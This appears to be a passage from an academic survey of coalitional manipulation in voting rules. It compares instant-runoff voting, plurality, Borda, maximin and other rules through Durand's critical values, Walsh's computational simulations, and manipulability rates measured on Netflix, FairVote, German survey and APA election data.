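Instant-runoff voting removes one option at a time, so a coalition for the park can defeat the library only by making it finish last in a round that still includes the park. Anyone whose ballot counts for the library in that round prefers the library to the park and so wouldn't join the coalition, which means the library keeps all their votes.

In a round with k options left, the library therefore has at least θ + (1 − θ)/k of the votes. For any θ above zero, this is more than the average share of 1/k. An option with more than the average share cannot be last, so the library survives every round. The critical value is zero for any number of options.

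Durand calls an option with this kind of support a Super Condorcet Winner. The option must have more than an equal share of the first places whenever the ballots are narrowed to any set of two or more options that includes it. With three options, it needs more than a third of all first places and more than half of the votes against each rival. An ordinary Condorcet winner needs only to win the head-to-head contests.

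If an election has a Super Condorcet Winner, instant-runoff voting elects it and no willing coalition of any size can change the result. At θ = 0.1 with three options, the library has 40 per cent of first places and beats each rival head-to-head with 55 per cent. The 450,000 people who prefer the park to the library can elect it under plurality but not under instant-runoff voting. Some elections without a Super Condorcet Winner are also safe.

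Even when the critical value is zero, the favourite is reliably protected in an election of ordinary size only if its expected lead is large compared with √n votes. If θ is 0.001 and there are a million voters, the library's expected head-to-head lead over the park is 1,000 votes, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The park beats the library in about 16 per cent of such elections, and in those the library is not a Super Condorcet Winner. If θ is 0.01, the expected lead is 10,000 votes and the park practically never wins.

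### Three more families of rules

Instant-runoff voting has drawbacks of its own. It can reject the Condorcet winner, and an option can lose because some voters ranked it higher. To help people who want a rule without these faults, Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, calculates critical values for all the standard rules that use rankings. Many of them fall into three families, and every rule in these families elects the Condorcet winner if there is one:

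- The maximin family also contains ranked pairs and Schulze, which settle circles by giving priority to larger majorities, and Young, which elects the option that would become the Condorcet winner after removing the fewest voters.
- The Baldwin family takes its name from a rule that repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda score. Nanson eliminates all options with below-average Borda scores at once. Kemeny finds the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' head-to-head preferences, and Dodgson counts the swaps between neighbouring options on the ballots that would make an option the Condorcet winner.
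- The Black family takes its name from a rule that turns to Borda if there is no Condorcet winner. Copeland counts head-to-head victories, and Slater finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities.

For each family, Durand identifies a stronger kind of Condorcet winner. All three kinds depend on how many voters prefer the winner to two rivals at once. If a coalition wants the park instead of the library, its members can pretend to prefer the rink, or any other option, to the library. The library then keeps only the votes of people who honestly prefer it to both the park and the rink. In perturbed culture, the expected share of these voters is θ + (1 − θ)/3.

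Under maximin, the coalition cannot increase the park's support against the library, which is (1 − θ)/2. It can succeed only by pushing the library's support against some other option down to that level. The library is a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner if this is impossible for every pair of rivals, which requires

θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2.

The critical value is therefore 1/7. The inequality is the same as for plurality with three options, but here it holds for any number of options, because the coalition works with only two rivals at a time.

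Under Baldwin, the coalition must push the library's Borda score down to the average among the remaining options. It can lower the library's support against many rivals at once, so each additional option helps it. The library is a Set-Safe Condorcet Winner if, for every set of rivals that includes the park, it would still keep more than half of all the head-to-head votes against that set, and if the same is true when any other rival takes the park's place. In perturbed culture the hardest set is the one with all m − 1 rivals. The library's share is (1 + θ)/2 against the park and (1 + 2θ)/3 against each of the others, so the condition is

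(1 + θ)/2 + (m − 2)(1 + 2θ)/3 > (m − 1)/2.

This gives a critical value of (m − 2)/(4m − 5).

The strictest condition is that, for every pair of rivals, more than half of all voters prefer the library to both. The library is then a Resistant Condorcet Winner. No coalition can make it appear to lose to any rival, so it is safe under every rule that elects Condorcet winners. In perturbed culture, this condition requires θ + (1 − θ)/3 > 1/2, or θ > 1/4. The Black family is the most vulnerable of the three because it needs θ > 1/4 to be safe.

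A Resistant Condorcet Winner is always Set-Safe, and a Set-Safe Condorcet winner is always Pair-Safe. These conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Dodgson is an exception in its family because a coalition can sometimes manipulate it even when the winner is Set-Safe, but it has the same critical value as the others.

The following table lists the critical values from the least vulnerable rules to the most vulnerable when there are five options.

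| Rules | Critical value of θ | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Maximin family | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Baldwin family | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Black family | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
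| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Kim–Roush | (m − 2)/m | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Coombs repeatedly eliminates the option with the most last-place votes, and Kim–Roush eliminates every option with more last-place votes than average. Bucklin elects the option with the best median rank. The value for the Black family applies to Slater only with four or more options and to Copeland only with five or more, because with fewer options the result depends on how each rule breaks ties.

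Which voting rule is least vulnerable depends on the number of options. The two-round system is less vulnerable than the maximin family with up to eight options, equally vulnerable with nine, and more vulnerable with ten or more. Borda is only moderately vulnerable with three options but among the most vulnerable rules with ten.

### The size of the coalitions

A rule's critical value shows whether a willing coalition can succeed but not how many people the coalition needs. For a million voters, three options and θ = 0.1, the required numbers differ greatly.

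| Rule | Voters who must change their ballots |
|---|---|
| Veto | usually fewer than 1,500 |
| Plurality | about 100,000 |
| Borda | about 100,000 |
| Instant-runoff | no number is enough |

Veto's figure is so low because the fixed ranking gives the library no advantage over the park under this rule. As Durand points out, veto penalises only the option ranked last. The library and the park each have about 300,000 last places and the rink has 400,000, so chance decides whether the library or the park wins. The gap between their last-place counts has a standard deviation of about 775. If the library is ahead, enough park supporters can move their last place from the rink to the library, and the rink is too far behind to benefit. Under impartial culture the rink often benefits, so a slight common preference makes veto more vulnerable.

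Xia had proved in an earlier paper that, for a wide class of strategic acts, the number of changes needed in a large election is almost always zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite. The result holds for every generalized scoring rule with whole-number scores, provided voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution. Veto, plurality and instant-runoff voting provide examples of the last three cases in the same electorate.

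### Coordination and resistance

In the plurality election with θ = 0.1, 300,000 people rank the library last. Half of them support the park and half the rink. If the rink supporters in this group vote for the park, the park wins by 450,000 to 400,000. If the park supporters vote for the rink instead, the rink wins by the same margin. But if both halves vote for their second choice, the park and the rink get 300,000 votes each and the library wins. The election is manipulable by Durand's definition, but the coalition fails unless its members agree on a candidate and trust each other to support it. The decoy plan in the two-round system requires even more organisation.

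Like Pritchard and Wilson, Durand assumes that nobody outside the coalition responds to it. Suppose all 150,000 recruits switch from the rink to the park. The rink's other 150,000 supporters prefer the library to the park, and if they respond by voting for the library, it wins by 550,000 to 450,000.

Durand accepts that critics may object to the lack of coordination costs and binding agreements, but also interprets manipulability another way. Even if nobody organises a coalition, some honest voters may realise after the election that they could have had a better result by voting differently, and may trust the voting rule less. The critical values are therefore useful as a measure of regret, but they are much weaker evidence about how often a coalition of 100,000 strangers would form.

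Perturbed culture also excludes some electorates that matter for the comparison, because its favourite always has many first places, while a real compromise candidate may have few. Durand constructs an example with nine voters and five options. One voter ranks the library first. Each of the other four options has two supporters, who all rank the library second. The library beats every rival by 7 to 2 and is a Resistant Condorcet Winner, so it is safe under maximin, Baldwin or Black. Instant-runoff voting eliminates it in the first round. Whichever option then wins, seven voters prefer the library and could have elected it by ranking it first.

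Durand reports that a preliminary analysis gives similar results for instant-runoff voting in the Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more it differs from a central one. That model still assumes independent voters and a single centre of opinion. If θ varied from one election to the next, the sharp change would disappear. For example, if θ were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, it would be below 1/7 about 71 per cent of the time, and that share of large three-option plurality elections would be manipulable.

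## Simulated elections and the difficulty of finding a manipulation

A coalition large enough to change a result still has to work out how to vote. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that under some rules this calculation might be so difficult that voters would give up and vote honestly. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later simulated millions of elections to see whether the difficulty would protect real elections. His simulations also show how a coalition's chances change as its size passes √n.

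### Hard in the worst case

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?* (Walsh, 2011) collects the known results for a coalition that wants to elect a particular option and knows how everyone else has voted.

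| Rule | Equal votes, any number of options | Weighted votes, three options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | fast method exists | fast method exists |
| Veto | fast method exists | NP-hard |
| Borda | NP-hard for a coalition of two | NP-hard |
| Instant-runoff | NP-hard even for one voter | NP-hard |

Every hard case in the table requires either many options or weighted votes, such as those of shareholders. With few options and equal votes, a manipulation is easy to find under most rules, because only the number of members who submit each ranking matters. Ten people choosing among six rankings can vote in about 60 million ways, but these produce only 3,003 different sets of totals, which a computer can check one by one. This shortcut doesn't work with weighted votes, because it also matters which members submit each ranking.

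A problem can be NP-hard even if nearly all cases are easy. In *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) studied distributions of votes that concentrate on hard cases, and concluded that coalitions can still manipulate scoring rules when the number of options is fixed. Walsh warns that these distributions may be of limited use. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) describes a proof by Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel about lone voters. When there are four or more options and the rule treats them alike, a voter who randomly reshuffles four neighbouring options on her ballot has a small but non-negligible chance of success, so a computer could find a manipulation by trial and error.

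### Deciding by coalition size

Procaccia and Rosenschein turned their theorems about coalition size into a procedure that barely looks at the ballots. Suppose a coalition of B added voters wants to elect the park. Procaccia and Rosenschein's procedure answers whether it can:

- If B is much smaller than √n, let the coalition vote in any way at all. Answer yes if the park wins and no if it doesn't.
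- If B is much larger than √n but much smaller than n, answer yes if no option has a higher expected score than the park, and no otherwise.
- For coalitions of any other size, give no answer.

When the electorate is large and voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution, these answers are almost never wrong.

Nobody could safely use the procedure to judge a single election, because the user must pick a cutoff for "much smaller" and know the options' expected scores. With a million coin-tossing voters, treating a bloc of 100 as small could give a wrong answer in up to 8 per cent of elections. The procedure is useful mainly as an argument that hard cases are rare when votes are independent. Procaccia and Rosenschein thought it might help researchers narrow their search for a rule that is usually hard to manipulate, or strengthen the case that no such rule exists. Coalitions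 of the order of √n remained unresolved, and Walsh then simulated them.

### Independent votes under the veto rule

Walsh began with weighted votes and three options under the veto rule, one of the simplest cases in which manipulation is NP-hard. In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, between 36 and 196 honest voters each veto one option at random, and each veto has a random weight of up to 256. A coalition with weights from the same range then tries to elect a chosen option. Each point on Walsh's graphs comes from 10,000 such elections. He counted an election as a success if the chosen option won, and ties went to the coalition. The success rate starts at 33 per cent, which is how often the chosen option wins without any help.

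When Walsh plotted the success rate against B/√n, electorates of every size followed the same smooth curve. He found that this formula fitted it well:

1 − (2/3) × e^(−B/√n).

The next table compares the formula with a normal approximation for large electorates. In the approximation, the coalition succeeds if it has enough total weight to raise each rival's vetoes to the level of the chosen option's.

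| B/√n | Coalition facing 100 voters | Walsh's formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 54% |
| 1 | 10 | 75% | 70% |
| 2 | 20 | 91% | 89% |
| 3 | 30 | 97% | 97% |

Walsh's formula is probably only a convenient summary of the data, though he hoped that someone would derive it from theory. It gives small coalitions a higher chance of success than the normal approximation does, and it cannot be right for very large ones. By the reasoning in Procaccia and Rosenschein's proof, the chance of failure must eventually fall exponentially in the square of B/√n, but in Walsh's formula it falls exponentially in B/√n. For a coalition of 10√n, the formula gives a 3 in 100,000 chance of failure, while the normal approximation gives less than one in a billion. Walsh's graphs stop at 5√n, where the difference is too small to see.

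Raising the maximum weight from 256 to 65,536 made no visible difference. This is expected, because it multiplies the coalition's strength and the leads it must overcome by the same factor. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution also left the curve unchanged. Very unequal weights would change it, because a few heavy votes make the leads much larger. If one voter in 100 had a weight of 100 and everyone else had a weight of 1, a typical coalition would need more than four times as many members as in Walsh's elections to have the same chance.

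### Independent votes under instant-runoff voting

When all votes have equal weight, manipulating instant-runoff voting is NP-hard only if the number of options can grow. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) therefore used equally weighted votes and many options. In the first experiment, a lone manipulator tried to elect a randomly chosen option. Walsh simulated 1,000 elections for each combination of up to 128 voters and up to 128 options. The manipulator had a real chance of succeeding only when there were few voters and few options.

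His program searched for a winning ballot by following the possible orders of elimination until it found such a ballot or proved that none existed. With 128 voters and 128 options, it examined about 159,000 positions on average and took about three minutes on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. The best known limit on the work needed in the worst case is proportional to 1.62^m for m options, which is more than 10²⁶ for 128 options. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that the calculation may be easy for a lone voter in any election with up to a hundred voters and a hundred options. Few people could rank more options than that, and a lone voter can rarely change the result of a larger election.

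The search becomes much longer as elections grow. Walsh fitted a curve in which each additional option adds only about 0.8 per cent to the work, but he doesn't say how many voters this applies to. In his timings, doubling both voters and options from 64 to 128 made the search take 165 times as long. He acknowledges that elections with hundreds of options could be hard.

Walsh then let coalitions of up to 4√n members try to elect a random option. Each election had between 4 and 64 honest voters and as many options as honest voters. Coalitions of √n members succeeded in about half of the elections. With 64 voters, eight people therefore had about an even chance of electing an option that would otherwise have won less than 2 per cent of the time. The curve was again smooth and did not become steeper as the electorate grew.

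These elections are very unlike a large public vote. With 64 voters and 64 options, each option gets one first place on average, so eight identical ballots are a large advantage. The theorems about √n assume a fixed number of options, so the experiment doesn't test them, but it suggests that the same scale may apply more widely. Walsh also made all coalition members submit the same ranking. This is easy to organise, but it rules out dividing the members between a favourite and a decoy, so a better-organised coalition might succeed more often.

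### Correlated votes and votes from real committees

Walsh also drew correlated votes from an urn that started with one ballot for every possible ranking. After each draw, he returned the ballot with enough copies to give the second voter a 50 per cent chance of matching the first. The elections had up to 64 voters and 128 options. A lone manipulator could quickly find a winning ballot or prove that there was none, and the work grew by an estimated 0.1 per cent with each additional option. Walsh got almost the same results when every voter preferred options closer to a favourite point on a line, or options further from a least favourite point.

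Much of this ease comes from the strong correlation between votes. When there are many options, 64 voters who draw from this urn submit only about five different rankings on average. In about 69 per cent of these elections, more than half of the voters submit the same ranking. The first choice in that ranking then wins immediately, and a lone manipulator cannot change the result.

For real votes, Walsh used two small sets of ballots:

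- Ten teams of scientists ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft.
- Ten members of a hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine, ranked three candidates.

To simulate larger elections, he drew repeatedly from the ten ballots and added duplicates of the existing options, with each voter ranking the duplicates in a random order. A lone manipulator's chances in the NASA elections resembled those under independent, uniformly random votes, and the calculations were again easy for both sets. But a simulated election with 128 voters contains only ten original opinions, each repeated about thirteen times, so the results are weak evidence about an election in which 128 people form their own opinions.

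Mossel and colleagues mention that Walsh's samples included correlated and real votes. However, Walsh rescaled coalition size by √n only for independent votes, and he used a single manipulator in the runs with the urn model and the committee ballots. Those runs therefore cannot show whether the √n scale holds when votes are correlated. In theory it should fail under the urn model, where a coalition needs a fixed share of the electorate, as it does under impartial anonymous culture.

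### Elections that require an exact split

Walsh did find hard cases, by constructing veto elections in which the coalition has no weight to spare. Suppose honest voters with a total weight of 10 all veto the library, and a coalition with a total weight of 20 wants the library to win. The coalition must give the park and the rink at least 10 vetoes each, so it has to divide its weight exactly in half. It can do this if its members have weights 7, 6, 4 and 3, since 7 + 3 = 6 + 4, but not if they have weights 9, 5, 4 and 2.

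For four people this takes seconds, but each additional member doubles the number of possible divisions, and a coalition of 24 has about 17 million. Whether any of these is exact depends mostly on the size of the weights. An exact split is likely if the weights are small compared with 17 million, because many divisions then give the same totals, and unlikely if they are much larger. In Walsh's simulations of these "hung" elections, the chance of success fell rapidly between these two cases, and the computation needed rose sharply at about the same point.

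A single independent voter usually removes the difficulty. If she vetoes the park or the rink, the coalition has some weight to spare and needs only an approximate split. If she vetoes the library, the coalition no longer has enough weight and certainly fails. Walsh found that the calculation became easy only if her weight was about the same size as the members' weights.

Walsh used similar reasoning to explain why hard cases are rare when votes are independent. The honest voters' totals typically differ by an amount proportional to √n, while the coalition's best division of its weight is usually almost exact. A hard case arises only if the coalition's total weight almost perfectly matches what it needs. He estimated that the chance of this is at most on the order of 1/(√B × 2^B), which shrinks faster than the number of possible divisions grows. He calls the argument heuristic, but his simulations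 support it. Even with weights of the size that makes exact division hardest, the program solved most elections with independent votes in a single step.

### Does a smooth curve mean an easy calculation?

In several well-known NP-hard problems, such as deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once (satisfiability), the chance that a solution exists drops suddenly at a critical point, and the hardest cases lie close to it. The change is more often smooth in problems that can be solved quickly, such as deciding whether two colours are enough for a map. Mossel and colleagues infer from their proof of a smooth transition that realistic distributions of votes are likely to produce easy cases, even for coalitions of the order of √n.

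The inference is reasonable but adds little in the setting where they proved it. They assume equal votes and a fixed number of options, and fast methods already exist for most rules under those conditions. Their theorem doesn't cover the hard cases, which arise from weighted votes or a growing number of options. Walsh's simulations are better evidence for those cases, since he observed smooth curves there and measured the computational work directly.

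Even in Walsh's simulations, the success curve does not show which coalition sizes require the most computation. Under instant-runoff voting, the longest searches were for coalitions well below √n, which had little chance of success, and searches became shorter as coalitions grew. The curve is also an average over many elections, so it could look the same even if one election in 1,000 were extremely hard to analyse.

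The hung elections fit the usual pattern, in which a sharp change and hard calculations occur together. But they use the same veto rule that gave a smooth curve and easy calculations when votes were independent. A rule's behaviour with independent votes therefore doesn't guarantee easy calculations when votes are closely coordinated. Such finely balanced elections would also be a poor defence against manipulation, because one unpredictable voter with enough weight can make the calculation easy.

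All of these simulations also assume that the coalition knows every other ballot before it votes. *Manipulation is Harder with Incomplete Votes* (2015) considers coalitions that know only parts of the other voters' rankings. In one version of the problem, the coalition must determine whether it can vote so that its option wins however the missing parts turn out. Under every voting rule, this is at least as hard in the worst case as the problem with full information. A coalition in a secret ballot may therefore face a harder calculation than Walsh's program did, although worst-case results don't show how often it would.

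## Evidence from real ballots and ratings

The real votes in Walsh's simulations came from ten teams of scientists and a ten-member committee. Other researchers have used much larger collections, including ballots from public elections, film ratings and surveys about politicians. They have measured how often some willing coalition, of any size, could have changed the winner, and how many voters it would have needed. Only the number of voters needed can show whether the required coalition grows in proportion to the square root of n in real elections.

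### Elections between films and between local politicians

Durand tested his critical values on two datasets. One consists of star ratings that Netflix users gave to films. To build an election with five options, a program takes the film that the most users rated, then the film that shares the most raters with it, and so on until it has five. The voters are the users who rated all five films and didn't give them all the same grade. The program then sets those films aside and starts again, stopping when fewer than 1,000 voters remain. This produces 2,243 elections, each with 3 to 11 films and 1,000 to 91,880 voters.

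Users could give only one to five stars, so with six or more films every voter rates at least two equally. Durand breaks such ties at random five times for each election, which produces 11,215 profiles.

The other dataset comes from FairVote, an American organisation that collects ballots from local elections for offices such as mayor and sheriff. It contains 162 instant-runoff elections, each with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters. Many ballots rank only some of the candidates, often because voters could list no more than three. Durand fills the empty places at random, 62 times for each election, producing 10,044 profiles. Because the 62 versions of an election differ only in these random additions, the dataset is hardly more informative about elections in general than 162 profiles.

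### How often instant-runoff voting is vulnerable

A Super Condorcet Winner makes instant-runoff voting safe from willing coalitions of any size. Durand checked how often real profiles contain one.

| Share of profiles | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| With a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| Where no willing coalition can change the instant-runoff result | 95.87% | 96.30% |

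Instant-runoff voting is therefore manipulable in at most about 4 per cent of the profiles in either dataset. A Super Condorcet Winner exists in 98 per cent of the safe profiles from Netflix and more than 99 per cent of those from FairVote, so checking for one misses very few safe elections in practice.

These results are also evidence against the impartial culture model. In that model, about 8.8 per cent of large elections with three options have no Condorcet winner, and the share is higher with more options. In the Netflix profiles, which have up to eleven options, the share is 0.7 per cent.

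The FairVote figure, though given to two decimal places, is imprecise. The rate of 3.7 per cent corresponds to only six of the 162 elections, so the true rate for elections of this kind could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 8 per cent.

### How well the model ranks the other rules

Other rules are far more vulnerable. If a profile has a Resistant Condorcet Winner, no rule that elects Condorcet winners can be manipulated. Such a winner exists in about 41 per cent of the FairVote profiles but only 7 per cent of the Netflix profiles, so these rules can be manipulable in up to 59 per cent and 93 per cent of profiles respectively. Black's rule comes close to both limits. By contrast, instant-runoff voting is manipulable in less than 12 per cent of the Netflix elections for every number of films.

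The rules also differ in how many options a coalition could elect. In Netflix elections with eleven films, willing coalitions could elect, on average, about 0.3 of the ten losing films under instant-runoff voting, about five under Schulze, about eight under Borda and nearly all ten under plurality.

Durand's model predicts the order of the rules from the number of options alone, and most of that order holds in both datasets. It does not predict these percentages. In elections with at least five options, the rates within the maximin family differ by less than half a percentage point. So do those within the Baldwin family, excluding the profiles that Durand's program could not classify, which make up about 5 per cent of the total for Dodgson. The maximin family's rates also closely match the share of profiles without a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner, so the theoretical condition again explains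 nearly all the safe elections.

The ranking of voting rules by vulnerability also changes with the number of options much as the model predicts. The maximin family, the Baldwin family and plurality are equally vulnerable with three films, then separate in that order as the number of films grows. The two-round system becomes more vulnerable than the maximin family between seven and eight films, slightly earlier than predicted.

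For four rules, the predictions are less accurate:

- Coombs is more vulnerable than the model predicts, whatever the number of films.
- Bucklin is more vulnerable than predicted with three films and less vulnerable with larger numbers.
- Veto and Kim–Roush have almost identical rates, although their critical values differ. With few films, both are less vulnerable relative to other rules than the model predicts.

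Durand attributes these failures to how perturbed culture models the lower ranks. Its fixed ranking gives one option extra first places, another extra second places, and so on, so only the bottom option gets extra last places. In real elections, the favourite probably also gets more second places than average and fewer last places. This flaw matters little for plurality and instant-runoff voting, which use only each voter's top remaining choice. It matters more for Veto, Coombs and Kim–Roush, which depend on last places, and for Bucklin, which often depends on second and third places.

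### Why the datasets differ

FairVote elections are much harder to manipulate than Netflix elections, mainly because their favourites are stronger. One candidate is the first choice of more than half the voters in 37 per cent of the FairVote profiles, but in only 5 per cent of the Netflix profiles. No willing coalition can defeat such a candidate under plurality or instant-runoff voting.

Part of this gap may come from how the profiles are built. A FairVote voter's first choice is always real, because the random additions fill only the lower places. A Netflix user who gives five stars to three films has one of them chosen at random as the favourite. If 60 per cent of users rate two films equally and the rest prefer the first by 60 to 40, random tie-breaking leaves the first film ahead by only 54 to 46. Random choices also move the whole profile towards impartial culture, where most rules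 are almost always manipulable.

The choice of options also affects how often a rule can be manipulated. The program groups films that many of the same people have watched, so a typical Netflix election is between several popular films, while a local election may include an incumbent and several little-known challengers. Neither dataset can therefore give a general rate of manipulability for a rule such as Borda. The ranking of the rules by manipulability is much more consistent across the two datasets than the percentages are.

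### Politicians rated in surveys

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, used the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly German survey in which people rate politicians on a numerical scale. In each of 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, they held an imaginary election for every possible set of three politicians. This produced 126,637 elections, typically with about 1,000 voters. If a respondent rated two politicians equally, the researchers divided that ballot equally between the possible rankings instead of choosing one at random.

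The next table shows their results alongside Durand's critical values for three options. A rule with a higher critical value needs a stronger favourite to be safe.

| Rule | Manipulable elections | Critical value in perturbed culture |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 2.0% | 0 |
| Maximin | 15.4% | 0.14 |
| Baldwin | 15.6% | 0.14 |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 0.14 |
| Black | 23.1% | 0.25 |
| Coombs | 34.3% | 0.25 |
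| Borda | 37.7% | 0.25 |
| Veto | 44.9% | 1 |

Whenever one rule has a higher critical value than another, its rate is at least as high. This is independent support for Durand's model, which the German study did not use. The model also predicts equal rates for plurality and maximin, and for Borda and Black, but in the surveys plurality is manipulable about 1.5 times as often as maximin, and Borda's rate is more than 14 percentage points higher than Black's.

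The number of elections again overstates the amount of evidence. A survey about 21 politicians produces 1,330 elections from the same group of respondents, and the same politicians appear month after month. As a check, Green-Armytage and colleagues built 847 more elections from American surveys. The safety scores of the 54 rules they studied have a correlation of 0.99 between the two countries.

They also compared the surveys with mathematical models of voters. Scores from impartial anonymous culture correlate at 0.98 with the German scores, but those from impartial culture correlate at only 0.57. Kim and Roush's theorem would suggest a low figure, since most rules score almost the same under impartial culture. A high correlation shows that a model matches the pattern across rules, but its percentages may still be wrong.

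The surveys also suggest that many rules would be safer if they elected the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and applied the original rule only when there isn't. This change turns Borda into Black and lowers its rate from 38 to 23 per cent. It lowers the rate for Coombs from 34 to 24 per cent.

Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that the change can never make a safe election manipulable, provided any majority of voters could elect whichever option it liked under the original rule. Suppose the original rule elects the library and no willing coalition can change this. Leaving ties aside, the library must be the Condorcet winner, because otherwise a majority would prefer some other option and could elect it. The people who prefer the park to the library are therefore a minority, so they cannot make the park beat the library head-to-head. At most they can create a circle of majorities.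 The new rule then falls back on the original rule, under which they cannot elect the park.

How manipulable a rule based on ratings instead of rankings appears depends heavily on what counts as an honest vote. Range voting elects the option with the highest total rating. If voters report their survey ratings, 82 per cent of the German elections are manipulable, because lukewarm voters can gain influence by exaggerating. If all voters first stretch their ratings to cover the whole scale, the figure falls to 30 per cent. Durand's thesis, *Towards less manipulable voting systems* (2015), also found range voting, approval voting and Borda particularly manipulable, and instant-runoff voting highly resistant.

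### The number of voters a coalition would have needed

None of these rates depends on the size of the coalition. Green-Armytage and colleagues mention weighting each manipulation by the number of people it requires, but leave this for later work.

In 1984, John Chamberlin, Jerry Cohen and Clyde Coombs used the ballots from five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association to calculate the size of the smallest coalition that could have changed the winner. Accurate Democracy's *Data on Manipulability* reprints their results. The table gives these sizes, with each size as a multiple of √n in brackets.

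| Year | Voters | √n | Plurality | Borda | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 11,560 | 108 | 500 (4.7) | 964 (9.0) | 2,110 (19.6) |
| 1978 | 15,285 | 124 | 552 (4.5) | 476 (3.9) | 801 (6.5) |
| 1979 | 13,535 | 116 | 551 (4.7) | 842 (7.2) | 1,240 (10.7) |
| 1980 | 15,449 | 124 | 778 (6.3) | 849 (6.8) | 1,006 (8.1) |
| 1981 | 14,223 | 119 | 1 (0.01) | 104 (0.9) | 566 (4.7) |

Under impartial culture with three options, a willing coalition of 2√n voters is usually large enough to change the result under plurality or Borda. In the psychologists' elections, a coalition of that size, about 240 people, could have changed only the 1981 result under either rule, and none of the results under maximin. In the other four elections, changing the plurality result would have required a coalition at least nine times as large as the average that impartial culture predicts for three options.

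In 1981 the two leading candidates were at most one vote apart under plurality. A result that close is unusual in any model. Under impartial culture with three options and 14,223 voters, it happens in little more than 1 per cent of elections. With the same ballots, changing the result would have taken 104 people under Borda and 566 under maximin, so an election can be as close as possible under plurality without being close under other rules.

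Under instant-runoff voting, no coalition, however large, could have changed any of the five results. But this depends on how the ballots of voters who ranked only some of the candidates are completed. The figures above assume that these voters would have ranked the remaining candidates as others with the same first choices did. Chamberlin and colleagues also tried completing the ballots so that no candidate gained an advantage. With that method, 35 voters (0.3√n) could have changed the 1978 instant-runoff result, whereas plurality would have required 552. So even if a rule can rarely be manipulated, a small coalition may be enough when it can.

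The completion method makes a large difference for Borda as well. When the filled places favoured nobody, Borda required a smaller coalition in all five elections, and its 1978 figure fell from 476 to 72. Plurality uses only first choices, so its figures are the same with both methods. Coombs's 1978 figure moved in the opposite direction, rising from 26 to 468.

Durand fills the empty places on the FairVote ballots at random, which is similar to the method that favours nobody. The psychologists' ballots suggest that this may make some FairVote elections look easier to manipulate under Borda than they were. They cannot show how much this affects the rates, because a smaller required coalition matters only in elections that would otherwise have had too few willing voters.

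### Do margins grow with the square root?

The psychologists' five elections were clearly less close than impartial culture predicts, but they are too similar in size to show how margins change as electorates grow. The largest had only about a third more voters than the smallest, so the results fit both a required coalition that grows with √n and one that stays a constant share of the electorate. In 1976, the required plurality coalition was 500 voters. In an electorate of a million, it would be about 4,650 under the first prediction and about 43,000 under the second.

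Penrose's measure, the squared lead divided by the number of voters, averages about 21 in the five plurality counts. That could reflect groups of voters who choose alike or a steady preference for one candidate, so this measure doesn't settle the question either.

Circular majorities provide indirect evidence over a wider range of election sizes. Accurate Democracy quotes a 2010 study in which Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann counted circular majorities in 20,087 elections from the Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation. They found them in 2.4 per cent of all the elections, but in only 0.7 per cent of the 883 elections with at least 350 voters. Under impartial culture with three options, the share would rise with the number of voters, from 5.6 per cent for three voters.

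A circle can form only if chance outweighs any general preference among the options. If head-to-head leads grew only with √n, chance would matter as much in large elections as in small ones, and circles would be about as common. Circles are less common in the larger elections, which suggests that leads usually grow faster than √n. The evidence is not conclusive, because the larger elections may have differed in other ways, such as the number of candidates. But it agrees with Gelman and colleagues' observation that large elections typically have much wider margins than coin-tossing would produce.

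### Honest preferences and possible plots

All of these calculations treat the recorded rankings as honest, which is most plausible where people had little reason to misreport. In *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith derive several million elections from the Netflix ratings and argue that Netflix users, unlike random survey respondents, have an incentive to report their real tastes. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, a study of four American Psychological Association elections with five options each, describes the voters' preferences as "likely sincere". The FairVote ballots come from instant-runoff elections, where strategic voting would rarely have helped.

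If some voters had already acted strategically, the results could be badly wrong. Suppose that 40 per cent of voters honestly favour the library, 35 per cent the park and 25 per cent the rink. If rink supporters making up 10 per cent of the electorate vote for the park instead, it wins under plurality by 45 to 40. A researcher who takes these ballots at face value would miss this successful manipulation, record the park as the honest winner and then look for a coalition that could defeat it.

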